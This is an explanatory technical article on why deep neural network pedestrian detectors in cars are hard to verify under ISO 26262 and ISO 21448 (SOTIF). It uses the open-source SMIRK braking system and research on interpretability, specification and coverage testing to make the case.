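# Why deep neural networks for car perception are hard to verify under ISO 26262 and SOTIF

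## Deep perception networks and the two safety standards

A deep neural network (DNN) is a mathematical function with many layers, whose numerical weights are learned from examples. Carmakers use DNNs called perception networks to turn camera images into lists of pedestrians, vehicles and road signs. The rest of the car's software acts on those lists, so the car may keep driving if a pedestrian in its lane is missing from the list.

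Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guide how manufacturers show that a car is acceptably safe. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning protection against harm from malfunctioning hardware and software. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning protection against harm from a system that works as built but is not good enough. Both rely on verification, which means checking that a component meets its stated requirements. Engineers who verify ordinary software can read its code. With a trained network, they can inspect every weight but cannot tell from the weights why the network gives the outputs it does. This non-interpretability is the main reason perception networks fit the standards badly.

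### A camera network for emergency braking

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking is a fairly simple function that relies on perception to brake when the car is about to hit someone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US crash-testing organisation, reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that such systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make almost no difference on dark roads.

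Carmakers rarely publish the internal design of these systems. SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, is a partial exception. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe its design in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* and present a full safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. They kept its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a driving system should work, as small as they could. The ODD is limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

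When the radar detects an object, a short program calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a perception network, which determines whether the object is a pedestrian. If it detects one, a second network checks whether the image is too different from the training images to trust, and hand-written rules reject implausible detections such as flying pedestrians. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, the car therefore won't brake in response to that image.

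The image itself is a grid of 752 by 480 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes about 1.08 million numbers, and these are all the network has to work with. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms many weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols, layer k computes

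hₖ = f(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

where hₖ₋₁ is the list of numbers coming in, Wₖ holds the layer's weights, bₖ its constants, and f is the non-linear function. Without f, the whole stack would collapse into one big weighted sum. In image networks, most layers apply the same small set of weights at every position, so that a pattern produces a similar response wherever it appears in the picture.

SMIRK's network belongs to the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once"), which processes each image in a single pass. Borg and colleagues describe three parts: a "backbone" that extracts features from the image, a "neck" that combines them at several scales so that the network can detect both near and distant people, and a "head" that produces the output. The head divides the image into a grid of cells, and each cell proposes rectangular boxes that might contain an object, with a confidence score for each box and a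 prediction of the object's class. Several cells usually propose boxes for the same person. To remove duplicates, the program divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover, and if this ratio is high, it keeps only the box with the higher score. It also drops boxes that score below a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian whose best box scores 0.48 does not appear in the output.

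The weights come from training on simulated images, which the developers generated so that they knew the exact position of each pedestrian. A training program compares the network's boxes with the true ones, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting network detects pedestrians without any line of code that defines what a pedestrian is.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. Their requirements for the network allow it to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, taken at ten per second, it must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. At 70 km/h the car travels about two metres between images, so one miss leaves two metres less for braking, and a full second of misses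 leaves nearly twenty metres less.

### ISO 26262: harm from malfunction

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) names two sources of risk. Random hardware failures happen unpredictably, as when a memory chip wears out. Systematic failures come from mistakes in design or manufacture, such as a programming error, and recur whenever the same circumstances do. In both cases, the system fails to do what its designers intended. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, quote the standard's definition of malfunctioning behaviour as failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent" and note the implicit assumption that a system that carries out its design perfectly will be safe.

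Work under the standard begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle and rate each hazardous event for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where it matters) and controllability (how easily the driver or others could avert the harm). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. The worst rating on all three gives ASIL D, and each step down on any of them lowers the level by one. The level below A is called "quality management", meaning ordinary good practice is enough.

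In SMIRK's analysis, missing a pedestrian is a somewhat more severe hazard than ghost braking, but it is also highly controllable because the driver can brake. The driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking. The high controllability rating for a missed pedestrian no longer holds if the car has no driver, which is why Koopman and Widen call controllability potentially problematic for uncrewed vehicles.

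Engineers set a safety goal for each hazard. The goal inherits the hazard's ASIL, as does every requirement derived from the goal, so a high ASIL means more rigorous work at every stage. The work follows the V-model, named after the shape of its diagram. On the left arm, engineers refine safety goals into system requirements, then software requirements, then a software architecture, and finally the design and code of individual units. On the right arm, they test the units, then the units in combination, then the finished software in its target environment. They check each design step against the one above it, and each test against the design step at the same height on the left arm.

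SMIRK's time-to-collision program shows how well this can work. The safety goal is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. One resulting requirement is to raise an alert whenever the time to collision is under four seconds. The program calculates this time by dividing distance by closing speed. At 15 metres per second, it must raise an alert at 45 metres, where the time is three seconds, but not at 75 metres, where it is five. A reviewer can read the code in a minute and, if an alert is missing, can find the faulty line and trace it to the requirement and the hazard.

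ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) applies the V-model to software, from safety requirements through architecture and unit design to testing, with recommended methods that depend on the ASIL. It excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when they have no faults. This exclusion hardly matters for a time-to-collision program, but it leaves out most of the safety problem for a pedestrian detector.

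Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, take up a point from earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues and observe that each step in the left arm of the V also depends on a full specification of the component's behaviour. A collection of pedestrian images is only a set of examples, not a full specification like "divide distance by speed".

### ISO 21448: harm without malfunction

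The second standard, ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022), states that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended function is safe and deals with deviations from it. ISO 21448 drops that assumption for functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to assess the car's surroundings, such as emergency braking and automated driving at every level.

The central term in SOTIF is functional insufficiency, and ISO (2022) defines two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the engineers set out to build. For example, if the specification omits an uncommon road sign, the car cannot handle it properly. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a sensor's short range or a classifier's low accuracy. Either kind counts only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour or leave the car unable to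 guard against foreseeable misuse by the driver.

Tests by IIHS appear to provide an example. Researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing a dark test track. When the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs, similar to those on a road worker's outfit, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down at any level of street lighting. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every trial but one. IIHS does not know why the other two cars failed to respond when the dummy wore the strips, so the cause could lie in the camera, the network or the logic behind them. Still, clothing that helps human drivers notice a person seems to have made two ordinary production cars less likely to respond to one.

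An insufficiency does no harm until something in the scene activates it, and the standard describes the path from one to the other as a chain of causes. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, extend this chain backwards by one link for DNNs and illustrate it with a missed stop sign:

1. The *safety concern* is an underlying property of the network or its data. Here it is brittleness, the tendency of a small change in the image to produce a large change in the output.
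2. The safety concern gives rise to a *functional insufficiency*: the network cannot reliably recognise stop signs with certain alterations.
3. A *triggering condition* in the scene activates the insufficiency. In the example it is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that someone has designed to mislead the network.
4. The result is an *output insufficiency*: the stop sign is missing from the network's output.
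5. The car does not stop at the junction, which is *hazardous behaviour* of the whole vehicle.

Only the first link is an addition to ISO's chain. The trigger is a slightly awkward choice because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and Borg and colleagues take it to exclude all deliberate attacks. Abrecht and colleagues give a second example that avoids this problem. A new type of sign that means stop appears on the roads, and the network has never trained on anything similar. The network may fail to recognise the sign, and the car may drive through. Or it may mistake the sign for a different one that also means stop, in which case the output is wrong but the car behaves correctly.

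A perception error also does not always lead to harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that harder braking later can make up for one missed detection, but a persistent miss of an obstacle ahead can end in a collision. The same failure to brake is harmless on an empty road. The trigger is usually a combination of conditions, such as a pedestrian in an unusual coat on a foggy day.

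Engineers cannot list every such combination, so ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by two questions: whether the developers know about them, and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. That gives four areas, which for a pedestrian detector might look like this:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Low sun behind a pedestrian, after tests have shown that the network misses people in it | An adult crossing in clear daylight |
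| **Unknown** | A type of clothing that nobody has tested and that hides its wearer from the network | An odd hat that nobody has tested and that makes no difference |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers can deal with a known hazardous scenario by improving the system or restricting its use, for example by switching a function off in fog. They must find an unknown one before they can do either. Reflective strips were in the unknown hazardous area for anyone who had not tried them, until the IIHS tests made the hazard known.

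Verification and validation divide along the same line. In the SOTIF process, verification checks that the system meets its requirements in the known hazardous scenarios. For SMIRK this includes running the network on images it has never trained on and counting whether it misses more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Validation asks whether meeting the requirements is enough for safety in real use. Is 7% low enough? Are there dangerous situations on real roads that nobody thought to write a requirement about? (Machine learning engineers also speak of "validation data", by which they mean images for tuning a network during development. That is a different thing.)

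To answer the validation question, developers need an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example of unintended emergency braking. The car must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers in a country cover M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is B = M/A, so the car may brake without cause at most once every B kilometres on average. With invented figures of a trillion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, B is five million kilometres. The developers then choose a validation target, such as a distance the test cars must cover without unintended braking. After release, the manufacturer must keep monitoring cars in the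 field, partly to check its risk estimate.

### One missed pedestrian, two standards

Suppose a car like SMIRK's hits a pedestrian after the network produced no box for that person. A hardware fault may have corrupted one of the weights in memory, or a mistake in the image-resizing code may have cut off people near the edge of the picture. Both are malfunctions, which ISO 26262 covers. If the chip and the code worked correctly but the network failed to detect someone in unusual clothes, the failure is a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448. That standard also covers inadequate specifications. For example, Borg and colleagues limited their requirements to people in upright poses, so a network that missed a person lying on the road would still have met its specification.

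A perception network therefore needs both standards. The chip it runs on can break, its software can contain bugs, and the function it has learned can be inadequate even when the hardware and software have no faults. ISO's overview of the two standards' scopes assigns functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, now addresses AI in road vehicles.

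The two standards are harder to separate than that allocation suggests. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which ISO 26262 is meant to control. Czarnecki and Kuwajima go further and hold that both standards address insufficiencies of components, though ISO 26262 does not cover those of AI components in enough depth. Problems with training data can be hard to assign to one standard. Labelling a thousand pedestrians as lamp posts looks like a development mistake, and Salay and colleagues count defects in the training set among the faults of a machine-learning component. Including too few people in reflective clothing looks more like a performance limit. Yet both problems take the same form in the trained network, as slightly different values across its weights.

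All these cases look the same in the log, with a pedestrian in the image and no box around them. An engineer has to find out why the box is missing to know which standard's remedies apply and what to repair.

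## What makes a network a black box, and why that differs from having no specification

An engineer who wants to know why SMIRK's network produced no box around a pedestrian can read the network's weights. She can also run the same image through it again and record the activations, the values that each layer computes. But she cannot tell which activations represent a coat, a leg or a patch of wet road, or whether the network combines them sensibly.

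Abrecht and colleagues trace this non-interpretability to two sources. First, a DNN learns its own features, which are the patterns it measures in an image, such as an edge at a certain angle. Engineers used to design these features by hand, but most of the ones a DNN learns make little sense to people. Second, the network combines its features through large numbers of neurons (the individual weighted sums in each layer) and non-linear functions, so even a feature that someone understood would be hard to follow through to the output. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, add that intuition helps little because people analyse a difficult scene by its lighting, its objects and how those objects behave, while the network operates on pixel values. It may therefore fail because of something that a person would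 not find difficult.

One remedy is to label each neuron with what it responds to, which occasionally works. *ESSI* (2026) cites early layers of the image network Inception, where researchers recognised filters for simple striped patterns, but describes such cases as the exception. Most neurons are polysemantic: they activate for several unrelated things. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) links this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. If a neuron responds to both umbrellas and wheel rims, an engineer cannot tell from its high value which of the two is in the picture.

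Researchers can now untangle some of this with sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, in the hope that each entry has one meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) used this technique to recover the intended route from inside a single-camera driving planner with 98.3% accuracy, though some features that responded to visible objects did not translate cleanly into braking. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the usual measures of how interpretable such features are do not correlate with one another, so an engineer still lacks a reliable way to check a feature's label. Non-interpretability is therefore a matter of degree and may lessen as methods improve.

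### Secrecy, randomness, complexity and error

People also call a component a "black box" when its supplier keeps the design secret. Publishing the design solves that problem. SMIRK is open source, but that doesn't make its network any easier to understand.

The trained network doesn't behave randomly, either. Training involves chance, because it usually starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. Once training ends, the weights are fixed and the same image normally gives the same output. Our engineer can therefore reproduce the missed pedestrian as often as she likes, whereas a fault caused by a loose wire may come and go.

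Size makes a network harder to read, but complexity alone does not make a component opaque. Reviewers can work through a million-line braking program piece by piece because its programmers gave each function a name and a purpose. Salay and colleagues also list a model's error rate separately from its lack of transparency. A network that missed only one pedestrian in a million would be no more readable than SMIRK's, while a rule that labelled every tall, thin shape a pedestrian would be easy to understand even though it was usually wrong.

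### A tree, a linear model and a model built from body parts

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes several meanings of transparency in a model. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether it can be proven to reach a unique solution. Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and three simpler models support this.

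A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. A small one for pedestrians might test whether an object is over a metre tall, whether it is narrower than it is tall, and whether it moves at walking speed. Anyone can follow it by hand, and every question has a plain meaning. A tree with 100,000 questions is too large for a person to work through as a whole, though the path from the first question to any one answer may still be short enough to check.

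A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

With five thousand inputs, a linear model is too large for anyone to hold in mind. Each weight still seems to show how much its input raises the score, but Lipton warns that this interpretation is fragile. A model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age and weak immunity. If the inputs are raw pixels, a weight shows only that brightness at one point raises the score, which is little reason to believe that a pedestrian is there. The linear model still has one large advantage over a DNN, because each input has the same effect whatever the others are. An engineer can therefore calculate what any change would do, whereas in a DNN the effect of one pixel depends on the rest of the image.

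A deformable part model represents a person as connected body parts that can shift relative to one another. When it mistakes a lamp post for a pedestrian, an engineer can see that it matched its leg part to the post. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, count it among the more transparent models, although developers still train it partly on examples. Engineers can interpret the model down to parts such as "leg" and "torso", but less easily below that level.

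SMIRK's network does worse than all three. Its input has over a million numbers, so nobody could simulate the network by hand, and its hidden layers mostly lack parts that anyone can name. People can at least look at its input, which is an image. Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well, and those can be harder to understand than an image.

### Explaining a model and explaining one decision

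As the large decision tree shows, interpretability depends on what someone wants to understand. Global interpretability means understanding the trained model as a whole, which *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) divides into grasping the entire model at once and understanding it module by module. Local interpretability means understanding a single prediction, such as why a given image produced no box.

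An investigator needs a local explanation after a crash, but an assessor who must approve the car before anyone drives it needs something closer to a global one, because the approval has to cover images that nobody has seen. Explaining many correct detections does not establish how the network will treat a person in an unusual coat. Lipton also notes that a map of the pixels that most influenced a decision may look very different after a single pixel changes.

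An explanation can also be false. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish introspective explanations, which describe the model's actual reasoning, from justifications, which are learned descriptions of how a person might justify the same prediction. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) makes a similar distinction and calls the after-the-fact kind "rationalizations". For example, a car might stop at a zebra crossing and display "stopping for a pedestrian". There is a pedestrian, and a human driver would have given the same reason, but the network may have responded to the stripes. An assessor who believed the explanation would expect the car to stop for the same person on an unmarked road, but it might not.

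Salay and Czarnecki accept only introspective explanations as a basis for safety assurance, because a justification does not reflect the model's internal process and so cannot support a conclusion about what that process will do next. A justification may still have other uses, such as reassuring a passenger or suggesting a situation to test. Lipton observes that people, too, may make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

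The distinction matters more now that some driving models write out their reasons before they act. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models. They kept the camera images unchanged and edited the model's written reasoning, for example by replacing a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path was clear. They then measured how far the planned path moved and subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. Changing the meaning moved the path only a little compared with blanking out the cameras. These models plan a path as well as detecting objects, and the link between their reasoning and that path is weak rather than absent. Still, their written reasons would give a safety case something close to an after-the-fact justification.

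### Nobody can fully specify "pedestrian"

A reviewer checks SMIRK's time-to-collision program against a requirement. Even if the network were as readable as that program, it would not be obvious what to check it against.

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues raised this problem for object recognition in general in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. Developers cannot describe all existing objects and their classes, so they work from samples. They know that a correct answer exists for every input but can write it down only for some. In the V-model, this leaves a gap between the safety goal and the software requirements. Engineers can test every neuron and show that each works correctly, but this does not show whether the car will brake when it should.

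Salay and Czarnecki work through the case of pedestrians. Let F be the function that the network should compute, which takes an image I and answers yes or no. For simplicity, take I to show a single object. A sufficient condition S and a necessary condition N then satisfy:

- if I meets S, then F(I) = yes
- if F(I) = yes, then I meets N

A complete specification would determine the answer for every image. Salay and Czarnecki offer a partial one, in which it is sufficient for an object to have two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture, and necessary for it to be less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres) tall.

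The sufficient condition covers only clear cases, so some pedestrians fail it, such as someone in a wheelchair, someone who has lost an arm, or someone whose head is behind another object. A mannequin in a shop window meets the condition but is not a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that their conditions hold with high likelihood, and they suggest a separate context rule to exclude shop windows. The height limit also has exceptions, such as a street performer on stilts, and the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, since their earlier paper with Queiroz used 9 feet.

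Even if both conditions always held, they would leave many cases undecided. A wheelchair user, a crouching child and a litter bin are all under 8 feet tall, and none is a standing figure with every limb in view. The partial specification doesn't settle how to classify them, so the developers have to rely on what the network has learned.

A partial specification is still useful. If the network reports a pedestrian three metres tall, a simple check can flag the error. Developers can also specify invariants, which are changes to the image that should not alter the network's answer. This can be written as F(g(I)) = F(I), where F is the network, I is the image and g is a change such as shifting the picture one pixel to the right or adding falling snow. An invariant applies to an unlimited number of images and doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. It must limit the size of the change, however,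 because enough added snow would hide a pedestrian.

Checking these conditions on real images raises what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. Their sufficient condition is a logical formula stating that the image contains two different legs, a torso, two arms and a head, and that these are connected. The formula is precise, but a program that applies it to a grid of pixels must first identify which pixels form a leg, and "leg" is no easier to specify than "pedestrian". Defining a leg by its knee and foot would require specifying those parts too. Even checking the height limit requires knowing how far away the object is and where its outline ends.

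Salay and Czarnecki suggest writing the specification in a form closer to the image, such as a wire-frame figure with bendable joints. Deformable part models do roughly this, which is another reason Salay and Czarnecki are interested in them. These models also need training examples, so they reduce the grounding problem but don't remove it.

### Why a training set does not fill the gap

Developers may lack a definition of a pedestrian but have any number of labelled pictures, which are not a substitute for a specification. A program could store every training image with its label and answer "no pedestrian" to any other image. It would be correct on the entire training set but lethal on the road. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a specification applies to a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set is finite and may not even be representative. Spanfelner and colleagues make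 the same point about thousands of hours of classified driving video, which would still cover only a very small part of all possible situations. They illustrate the danger with a few samples that a straight line fits well, although the true relation is a sine curve.

A good fit to the training set does not verify a network. Training aims to produce that fit, so it is not an independent check. Dangerous situations are also often rare, so a training set that mirrors ordinary traffic will contain few of them.

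The loss function, the formula that measures error during training, applies to any labelled image. Abrecht and colleagues allow that one could call it a partial specification of the intended behaviour. But a standard loss does not reflect that mistaking a person for road surface is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck.

### Equal test scores, different networks

A finite set of examples does not determine the answer for every other image, so training can produce many different networks that all fit the examples well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that score about equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data.

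They trained the image network ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs the fifty networks averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one to another. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary scores gave almost no indication of which networks would do better on the pixelated versions.

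D'Amour and colleagues also tested the networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and arrangements. Pairs of networks disagreed on 51% of these pictures, against about 25% of ImageNet photographs from the same classes. Part of that increase is unsurprising, because the networks got only 26% of the ObjectNet pictures right and two wrong answers can easily differ, so the pixelation result is cleaner evidence. A larger type of network with more pre-training did much better on both tests, but its copies still varied more on pixelated images than on ordinary ones.

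Poor training data can also give every copy of a network the same flaw. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks did predict cancer in the training pictures, so retraining with a new seed would probably not help. In underspecification, by contrast, the data allow several solutions, and chance determines which one training produces. In a set of pictures where nearly every pedestrian's head and legs are visible, a network that relies on heads and one that relies on legs could score equally well. Their outputs would differ for someone whose legs are hidden behind a parked car.

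A later paper on medical models, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), found fewer conflicting predictions among models with higher capacity, and among groups of models that abstain when they disagree. When the models abstain, a doctor can look at the case again, but a car approaching a pedestrian at 70 km/h has to brake or keep going without waiting for a review.

### Removing one obstacle at a time

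Non-interpretability and the lack of a specification usually occur together, but they cause different problems. In Salay and Czarnecki's assessment of ISO 26262, non-interpretability mainly undermines verification, while the lack of a specification undermines both verification and testing.

If a network were fully readable, a reviewer could find faults in it even without a specification. Salay and Czarnecki note that a person can spot "bad logic" in a pedestrian detector because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. The reviewer could discover that a network relies on legs, distinguish between two networks with the same test score, or trace a missed detection to its cause. But she could not show that the network's rules were complete, because nobody can say what a complete set would contain. For example, she might find sensible rules for adults, children and wheelchair users,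 but never think to look for one about people lying in the road.

With a perfect specification and an unreadable network, developers could automatically check the network's answer for any image and produce unlimited correctly labelled training pictures. That would remove much of the underspecification, since they could add examples of any case the original data didn't settle. But they could run only a finite number of tests, and a failed test still wouldn't show why the network failed. If the network relied on legs to recognise pedestrians, developers would find out only by testing pictures with the legs hidden.

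This second situation would rarely arise in practice, because a specification precise enough to decide whether any image shows a pedestrian would itself be close to a pedestrian detector. Salay and Czarnecki propose that where developers can fully specify a safety requirement and implement it acceptably by programming, they must do so and not use machine learning. In their example, "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs a trained model, whereas ordinary code and suitable sensors could handle "detect obstacles within 10 metres". Even "obstacle" may be harder to specify than this example suggests. Spanfelner and colleagues describe how a radar that cannot measure height might mistake a drinks can or a gully cover for a car.

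A component that engineers can both read and specify can still be unsafe. Spanfelner and colleagues recount a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009. The designers of an airbag had defined an accident as acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction. The rule was complete, and the system implemented it correctly. But when a car hit a pothole hard enough to exceed that value, the airbag went off and caused an accident.

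## Which ISO 26262 verification methods fail on a trained network

A reviewer who thought of potholes could have found the airbag's flaw by reading its one rule. ISO 26262 relies on many checks of this kind. Salay and Czarnecki call its approach to software a "safety assurance principle": if developers work with enough rigour, they can reduce the remaining risk from software failures to an acceptable level. Unlike with a chip, they do not have to measure how often the software fails. Part 6 lists methods for each stage of the V-model, and the ASIL determines how strongly it recommends each one. For example, it highly recommends independent parallel redundancy (two separately built components doing the same job) at ASIL D, but makes no recommendation about it at ASIL A.

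The verification methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262 assume that someone wrote the software. Programmers write a perception network's inference code, which carries out the multiplications and additions, but training produces the weights, which the code loads from a file. The same code could detect pedestrians or traffic signs, depending on the weights. Most of Part 6 works well on the inference code, so a method's usefulness for verifying the network depends on how much it can reveal about the weights.

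### Coding guidelines

The 2011 edition of Part 6 lists eight topics for coding guidelines, such as low complexity, strict data types and naming conventions. It adds ten design principles for individual units, including initialising variables, using each variable name for only one purpose and avoiding recursion (functions that call themselves). These rules make mistakes less likely and code easier to review.

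A file of weights has no variable names, so the rule about them does not apply. The file complies with the ban on recursion whatever values the weights have. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that the ten design principles apply poorly to machine learning, but they would keep the purpose of some coding guidelines, including low complexity and naming conventions, as a reason to prefer a more readable type of model.

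### Walkthrough and inspection

In a walkthrough, a programmer takes colleagues through the code step by step. An inspection is a more formal review, often with a checklist. Suppose a reviewer of SMIRK's network comes to a weight of 0.0137 in the ninth layer. No requirement mentions that weight, and she cannot tell from the surrounding weights whether it should be larger, smaller or negative. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) note in *Safely Entering the Deep* that a modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights, and they list source code review among the techniques that do not apply. Their workshops with Swedish automotive experts confirmed their view that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs".

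Salay and colleagues are slightly more hopeful and count walkthroughs among the techniques that developers could adapt. A team can review the parts around the weights, such as the labels, the arrangement of the layers and the training procedure. Salay and Czarnecki propose requiring a review of the training procedure, which could reveal, for example, that the camera was at a different angle during data collection than it will be on the car. But such a review cannot distinguish between networks that came from the same procedure. The fifty ImageNet networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained differed only in their random seed, so they would all have passed or all have failed.

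### Static analysis

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, ran an industry-standard tool on the source code of YOLO, the network family that includes SMIRK's network. Their project partners had used YOLO in an early prototype of a golf buggy's speed control system. The tool found files that the program opened but never closed, and unchecked memory operations that could make the program load wrong but plausible weights. In a demonstration program for live video, two processes could access the same camera image at once. If this corrupted the image during classification, the network could miss an object.

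Engineers can fix all these problems without understanding the network. But the analysis covered only the source code, so if the weights made the network ignore children, the tool would produce the same report. Bloomfield and colleagues also found almost no comparable tools for Python, the language developers use for much machine-learning software.

Static analysis is less useful when applied to the learned function. Control-flow analysis, for example, traces the different routes a program can take, but a network like SMIRK's runs through the same layers for every image. Engineers can also convert the whole network, weights included, into plain C code and check it with a general-purpose program verifier. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents a benchmark of such code and reports that these verifiers sometimes give incorrect results and scale much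 worse than provers built specially for networks.

### Requirements-based tests

For a requirements-based test, engineers derive inputs from a requirement, run the component and check the results. They do not need to see inside the component, so the method works on a network for any behaviour the specification covers. For example, SMIRK's developers can use labelled images to check the 7% limit on missed pedestrians. Tests of a component's interfaces and its memory and computing needs also work unchanged.

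Choosing test cases is harder. For this, Part 6 lists boundary values and equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the component should treat alike. For SMIRK's four-second alert threshold, a tester might try 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 seconds, plus one value well below and one well above. Because the code makes a single comparison, a correct alert at two seconds is good evidence that the code will also alert correctly at 2.5 seconds. Adults in clear daylight are also an equivalence class, but nobody knows whether the network treats them all alike, so one correct detection is much weaker evidence that it will detect the next adult.

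Failed tests are also treated differently for a network than for conventional software. Salay and Czarnecki point out that, at every ASIL, each failed software test is serious and needs careful assessment, because programmers can eliminate every error on a known input. Hardware is allowed a very low failure rate because random faults are unavoidable. SMIRK's 7% allowance is closer to the hardware approach, since each missed pedestrian counts towards a permitted rate. The comparison is imperfect because the network's misses are not random.

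Requirements-based testing can be complete for some networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method for networks whose inputs take a limited number of discrete values. Developers run every possible input, compare each output with a formally defined correct answer and fix all remaining errors, so they don't need to interpret the weights. This method doesn't work for a pedestrian detector, which has far too many possible inputs and no formal definition of the correct output.

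### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of statements that have run, and branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at decision points that have occurred. Part 6 also lists a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) explains that MC/DC requires tests to show that each basic condition in a decision independently affects the outcome.

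SMIRK's decision to brake, once the radar has raised an alert, depends on three conditions:

brake = pedestrian detected AND image familiar AND detection plausible

The traditional form of MC/DC needs at least N + 1 tests for N conditions, so the three conditions here need at least four. In one test, all three conditions hold and the car should brake. In each of the others, exactly one condition fails and the car should not brake. If a programmer had forgotten the plausibility check, the test in which only that check fails would expose the mistake, because the car would brake.

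The inference code for a layer of a network looks very different. In simplified form:

```
for each neuron i:
    total = b[i]
    for each input j:
        total = total + W[i][j] * x[j]
    if total < 0:
        total = 0
    output[i] = total
```

The only decision in the code that depends on the image is whether a neuron's total is below zero. With thousands of neurons, almost any image produces some totals below zero and some above, so a single image usually runs every line and takes both branches. That also satisfies MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition. All three coverage measures reach 100%, and they normally would even if someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers and the network could no longer detect anything.

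*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found the same on real networks, including image classifiers and steering networks. One randomly chosen input gave 100% code coverage for most of them, and ten inputs did so for all of them. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left for one image but, for a slightly darker version, turned right and crashed into a guardrail. Inference code like the example above would reach full coverage on either image. The paper proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate, instead of code coverage.

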